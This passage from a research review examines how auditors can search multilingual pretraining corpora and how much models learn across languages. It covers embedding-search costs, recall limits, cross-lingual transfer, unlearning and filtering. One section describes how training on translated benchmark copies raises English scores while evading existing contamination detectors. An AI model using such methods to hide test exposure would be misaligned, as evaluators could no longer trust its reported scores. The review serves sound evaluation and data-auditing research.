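The embedding systems in the first results table, from NeuCLIR, belong to the last type. They use PLAID, which stores a vector for each token (*Extending Translate-Train for ColBERT-X to African Language CLIR*, 2024). The 32 bytes are an assumption about how far the vectors can be compressed. The 17 TB needed at the smallest setting is similar to the size of a compressed exact-search index of the same text, which would be about 15 TB if a token averages four bytes. The actual number of pieces would be higher, because the last piece of each document is usually partly empty.

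Computing the vectors takes more effort than storing them. If one graphics processor handled 500 pieces a second, the whole index would take 389 days, or about four days on 100 processors. Translating the documents would be far slower, because a translation model has to generate every word. At an assumed 10,000 tokens a second, one processor would need about 4,200 days to translate the 3.6 trillion tokens from FineWeb2, compared with 163 days to embed them. Translating the queries takes very little computation by comparison, even into 1,000 languages.

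Comparing a query with every vector requires reading all 17 TB. Search engines avoid this by grouping similar vectors in advance and reading only the groups closest to the query, which is fast but misses relevant pieces in other groups. An auditor can accept a slower search. With a list of 1,000 queries, the auditor can read the vectors once, comparing each with all the queries.

Another limitation is that each vector summarises a whole piece of text, so an abusive sentence in a 512-token news article has little influence on the vector. Cutting the text into 128-token pieces would help, but it quadruples the storage.

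### Finding every document

Search engines are built for people who want a few good results, so most trials emphasise nDCG@20, which ignores everything after the twentieth result. On the Chinese technical abstracts, the system with the best nDCG@20 (0.496) had a recall of 80.7%, while another system had a recall of 93.7% but an nDCG@20 of only 0.388. The second system is better for someone who must find every relevant paper.

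The graduate students who wrote the technical topics searched the abstracts themselves, mostly in one language at a time, and noted the relevant ones they found. As a ranked list, these notes scored 0.407, better than the embedding system in the table, but they contained only 26.7% of the relevant abstracts that the judges eventually identified. The students had up to ten hours for five to eight topics and weren't trying to be exhaustive. Even so, a skilled searcher who sees good results can easily believe the search is nearly complete after finding a quarter of the relevant material.

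Reported recall is also too high, because a relevant document that no system ranked near the top doesn't enter the pool for judging and counts as irrelevant. Lawrie and colleagues found in the 2022 round that for topics with many relevant documents, deeper pools kept turning up more.

The problem is worse in larger collections. A list of 1,000 documents covers about 0.03% of NeuCLIR's Chinese collection. The same share of FineWeb2's 636 million Mandarin documents would be about 200,000 per topic. An auditor who reads only the first 1,000 should expect much lower recall than the table shows. A language model could judge all 200,000, but its errors would reduce recall further.

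Embedding search also requires the auditor to choose a cut-off, because every piece of text has some similarity to every query. Exact search returns a definite set of matches, which may be empty. One cut-off may not suit every language, since a similarity of 0.7 may indicate a good match in Spanish but noise in Somali.

The trials don't test whether a system can prove that a corpus contains nothing on a subject, which is harder still. In 2024, the organisers dropped any news topic with fewer than two relevant documents in a language, because such topics can't separate good systems from bad. For example, in 2022 no system found a relevant Chinese document about corruption at Russia's Vostochny spaceport, so every system scored zero on that topic, even if its search was perfect.

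Suppose an auditor runs a search with 90% recall, reads all the results and finds nothing relevant. If the corpus held two relevant documents and the misses were independent, the chance of missing both would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if both documents use the same slang term, or are in a language the model barely knows, a search that misses one will probably miss the other.

A random sample avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the query, but it works only for common material. If an auditor reads 3,000 random Mandarin documents and finds nothing relevant, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are relevant. FineWeb2 could still contain up to about 636,000 relevant Mandarin documents.

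## What models learn from text in another language

When a search misses a Korean page, the consequences depend on whether a model trained on that page can use its content only when asked in Korean or also when asked in English. Researchers call the latter cross-lingual transfer. Two studies found substantial transfer after training models on translated exam questions, but experiments with invented facts have mostly found little.

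### Translated test questions

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on translated copies of an English test could raise its score on the original. The experiments used two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B, and three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (about 14,000 questions on academic subjects), ARC Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). The team used Llama 3 to translate each test into seven languages, then trained a separate copy of each model on each translation and gave it the original English questions.

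| English score after training on | Nothing extra | English copies | French copies | Korean copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MathQA | 42% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 64% | 98% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama 3, ARC | 61% | 92% | 75% | 46% |
| Qwen 1.5, MathQA | 39% | 96% | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen 1.5, MMLU | 60% | 98% | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen 1.5, ARC | 64% | 97% | 69% | 53% |

MMLU scores rose by about 1 to 17 points across all seven languages. Half of the 14 ARC scores fell, possibly because of poor translations. European languages generally helped more than Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

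The MathQA results may be the least informative, although they look the most alarming. Most of the answers are numbers, which look the same in Korean and English, so the model had less to transfer between the languages. For the same reason, an auditor could find translated copies of such questions by searching for their numbers.

The team then tried three existing methods for detecting that a model has seen a test. One gives the model a question and measures the percentage of answer options it reproduces word for word. On MMLU, Llama 3 scored 10% before the extra training, 73% after training on the English copies and 2–5% after training on the translated ones, so this method detected the English copies but none of the translations.

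In another test, the team replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions, which makes the test easier for a model that can tell which answer fits the question. The original Llama 3's MMLU score rose from 64% to 90%, while the score of the model trained on French copies fell from 79% to 36%. That model had apparently learned to recognise certain answers as correct without learning which questions they belonged to. Recognising a French answer in English is a form of transfer, but it is much less than being able to answer the questions.

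Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment in Arabic with four small models. They trained each model on English questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test translated into Arabic. In all four models, English MMLU scores rose with the amount of Arabic.

| Model | No Arabic copies | All Arabic copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
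| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

They also ran a likelihood test, which looks for text that the model predicts with unusual confidence. The result is the probability that the test ranks a question from the training data above one that was not in it, so 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, the result was between 0.33 and 0.44. On a second task, in which the model finds answers in a supplied passage, the Arabic copies had mixed effects, and Mistral's score fell by more than half.

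Abbas and colleagues propose checking instead whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose with the Arabic training, but it is hard to interpret. After full exposure, Gemma gave the same answer in all three languages to 85% of the questions, but its English accuracy was only 28%, so most of that agreement was probably on wrong answers.

Both studies trained models on test questions in concentrated form. Yao and colleagues trained for 36 passes over a single test in a single language, while a web corpus would rarely repeat the same page that often without other text in between. In the Arabic study, the models with more Arabic copies also received more training overall, and the study did not include a comparison with the same amount of unrelated Arabic text. The results show that translated text can change a model's English answers and escape detection,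 but they provide little evidence about the effect of a few scattered web pages.

### Facts that stay in one language

Scattered pages are closer to what Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, studied. They trained models from scratch on half English and half Arabic or Russian text, and mixed in short passages about 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in passages drawn from a set of 200–300 different wordings. Because the facts were invented, the team knew exactly how often the model had met each one. It then asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted a line:

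English accuracy = a + b × (English mentions) + c × (Arabic mentions)

The ratio c / b is the value of one Arabic mention, measured in English mentions. On the fitted line for a model with 360 million parameters, 1,000 English mentions added about 49 percentage points to accuracy and 1,000 Arabic mentions added 0.3. Averaged over both directions, a mention in the other language was worth 0.9% of a native one for English and Arabic, and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure for Arabic was 5.9%.

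These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% estimate runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true value may be zero. The straight line also fits imperfectly, because accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so mentions and levelled off near 1,000. A curve that allows for this gave a value below 0.2% at both sizes, though the team considers that estimate harder to interpret.

The same study traced much of the barrier to tokens. Gaber and colleagues made a second "language" by giving every English token a different number. The grammar was identical, but facts did not pass between the two at all. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order, the value of a mention rose to 12.6%, and the same change in Russian raised it to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it had no effect, so languages need to share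 tokens that mean the same thing, not just letters.

This suggests that French or Spanish text would transfer to English better than Arabic text does, as it did in the translated tests, but Gaber and colleagues didn't test a pair of related languages. They also transliterated the invented names, so no name had the same tokens in two scripts. Real pages often keep product names, formulas and figures in their international form, which might help a model connect pages in different languages. Pages that mix languages, like those in PaLM's training data, might help too, but when the team swapped words between English and Arabic in up to 60% of documents, the value of a mention reached only 2.2%.

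Facts taught after pretraining can also transfer poorly to another language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught copies of Qwen2.5 7B the details of 200 fictitious authors, each copy in one language, and asked about them in five. Another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The model taught in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 in Turkish and 11 in English. The models taught in Chinese, German and Russian scored between 8 and 16 in English.

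The form of the question probably explains part of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results. Their models only had to recognise the right option, whereas Xiang and colleagues' models had to write the answer. When told to reply to English questions in Turkish, the model taught in Turkish scored 33 points higher. The model taught in English gained 61 points on German questions when it replied in English. The models could therefore use some of their knowledge when questioned in another language, but couldn't express it in that language.

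Models can also fail to recall facts documented mainly in one language when a question about them is translated into another. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that translating a question into English can produce a plausible but wrong answer because the model lacks the relevant fact in English. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that exploring several languages before answering improved every model it evaluated. A model that does this could state a fact learned from Korean text in an English conversation, even if a direct English question would not elicit it.

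### Does transfer grow with the model?

Early evidence that models learn from text in another language comes from influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular training passage had counted for more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) translated queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of English training passages on the answers. The influence was almost zero in a model with 810 million parameters and much larger in one with 52 billion. The test covered a handful of queries and measured only how English text influences answers in other languages. An auditor worried about missed documents needs to know how text in other languages influences answers in English.

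Gaber and colleagues found only weak evidence that a foreign mention becomes more valuable as models grow. The value of an Arabic mention rose from 0.9% in their smaller model to 5.9% in their larger one, but they warn against reading much into differences of a few points. The larger model still transferred nothing between the two copies of English. They argue that scores improved more in earlier studies because larger models learn every fact better, including in the second language. This raises scores without increasing the value of a foreign mention relative to a native one.

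Leading commercial models probably have far more than 7 billion parameters and were trained on much more text, so they may transfer more between languages than these experiments suggest. An auditor therefore can't treat the low figures as an upper limit.

### Unlearning in one language

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further to stop giving certain answers, which is called unlearning. If knowledge were shared between languages, unlearning in English would remove it in every language. Xiang and colleagues tested this by making their models unlearn a few of the fictitious authors. The table shows how well each model still knew those authors in the language it had learned them in.

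| Facts learned in | Score before | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of what the models had learned in German and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, but almost none of what they had learned in Russian and Chinese. The test was small, removing only 1% of the authors at a time, though the team repeated it with five different selections. Analysis of the models' internal states also suggested that unlearning mostly suppresses answers instead of erasing the underlying knowledge.

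Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model the same kind of facts in ten languages at once, then had it unlearn them in one. They conclude that the effect stays largely in that language. In their example, a model that had unlearned an author in English named the wrong prize in English but still gave the right one in French. In some of their measurements, the effect spread more than that conclusion suggests. Unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the right English answer to 20% of its earlier level, and unlearning in English cut the probability of the right Russian answer to 38%. Both findings may hold because a lower probability doesn't always change the answer.

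The results were different for stereotypes. When Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" over stereotyped answers about nationalities, it chose the stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages. The training may have taught one general habit, which transfers across languages more easily than hundreds of separate facts. The pro-government tone that spread from Chinese into other languages in the state-media experiment fits the same pattern. Gaber and colleagues also found that adding Arabic text made a model slightly better at predicting English, even though the facts did not transfer.

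Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, compared six unlearning methods in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hindi. Most failed outside the language of the training. But most had also failed in English alone, so this result partly reflects weak methods. The exception was the pair's own method, which removes a set of directions from the model's weights. They found three things that help forgetting spread:

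- Newer models did better than their predecessors, such as Llama 4 compared with Llama 3.
- Unlearning in several languages together worked better in the remaining language than unlearning in one, for every language they left out.
- Unlearning in English carried over to Hindi in Latin letters better than to Hindi in its usual script.

### Filtering in one language

Removing text before training avoids the problem of suppressed knowledge, but only for text the filter recognises. Adding a classifier that understood Korean to O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline wouldn't help much, because it would receive only the pages that the English word list had flagged.

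Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. The filter became more effective as models grew. For the largest, they estimate that a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered one on medical text. Filtering also worked despite labelling errors when the model had enough training. If transfer between languages also grows with model size, a good filter would be more effective on larger models, but those models would also learn more from any language the filter doesn't cover. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

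The closest test of filtering a single language is *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026). They took a small English model trained on 187 billion tokens and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, from the Persian text in several ways, leaving the English text unchanged. They then tested for each fact in Persian, with four plausible wrong answers.

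| Persian text in training | Share of Persian tokens removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian, among facts the model knew in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Without a random selection of other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% |

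Filtering the Persian text removed most of the gain from Persian training, even though the English text still contained the facts. Deleting text at random did no damage, so the loss came from the missing facts, not from having less text. Deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer left much of the knowledge in place, probably because the model could still connect the two across neighbouring sentences. A filter that deletes only matching sentences therefore removes less knowledge than you would expect from its hit count.

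Little knowledge transferred from English to Persian, and the amount depended on how common the subject was in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model got 46–51% of the facts it knew in English right when asked in Persian. Persian historical figures and other subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for other subjects.

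The experiment runs from English to Persian, and the model has only 572 million parameters. If the reverse direction works similarly, a model trained with only its English text filtered would do badly on the filtered subject in English but retain what it learned about that subject from Persian text.

### When a missed document matters

The argument for worrying about every missed document depends on strong transfer between languages. If a model can use what it learns from Korean text when working in English, it may acquire the ability from Korean copies that no English query would find, even if the English filter is perfect. The translated tests show that this can happen, at least when the copies are concentrated and the model only has to recognise an answer.

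The opposing argument is that copies of a fact in other languages add little when English copies are plentiful. A model trained on thousands of English copies has already learned the fact, so its English answers will be the same whether or not an auditor found the Korean pages. If so, failing to find pages in other languages matters most for content that is rare or absent in English.

The measurements by Gaber and colleagues allow a rough calculation. If each mention in another language is worth a fraction v of an English one, then:

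total in English mentions = English mentions + v × mentions in the other language

The table uses their lowest and highest values for English and Arabic, and an invented value of 50% for strong transfer. Learning levels off by about 1,000 mentions of a fact.

| Fact | English mentions | Missed mentions | Total if v = 0.9% | Total if v = 5.9% | Total if v = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in English | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,009 | 5,059 | 5,500 |
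| Rare in English | 10 | 1,000 | 19 | 69 | 510 |
| Filtered out of English | 0 | 1,000 | 9 | 59 | 500 |
| Rare everywhere | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10 |

The missed pages change nothing for the common fact at any rate of transfer, but they supply about half or more of what the model can use in English for the next two. The third row shows the result of English-only filtering. Before filtering, that fact might have belonged in the first row, where the foreign copies hardly mattered, but deleting the English copies makes the foreign ones the only source.

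The calculation treats all mentions as equal and covers only questions in English. A model trained on 1,000 Korean mentions of a fact will usually know it well in Korean, whatever the rate of transfer, and anyone with a translation tool can ask in Korean. Weak transfer therefore makes the content of a missed document harder to find in English but does not make the document harmless. It also makes tests of the finished model less reliable. An evaluator who used English to question the model taught in Turkish about the fictitious authors would have seen a score of 11 and concluded that it had learned little about them.

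The balance differs by type of content:

- **Private details** about someone in Turkey are likely to appear mainly on Turkish pages, so English copies won't have made the Turkish ones redundant. Telephone numbers and email addresses also look the same in every language, which may make them easier to carry across.
- **Technical knowledge** is often abundant in English, so foreign copies matter little until a developer filters the English ones.
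- **Attitudes and habits** seem to spread between languages more easily than facts do, so an auditor looking for propaganda or stereotypes has more reason to worry about effects outside the language of the text.
- **Abuse** does its harm in the language in which people read it. A model that learned Filipino insults from unfiltered pages can insult Filipino speakers without any transfer to English.
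- **Exact wording** probably depends on copies in the same language. In the influence-function study, the 100 training passages with the most influence on a famous quotation all contained almost the same words. A missed translation of a private letter could reveal what the letter was about, but is unlikely to let a model recite the original.
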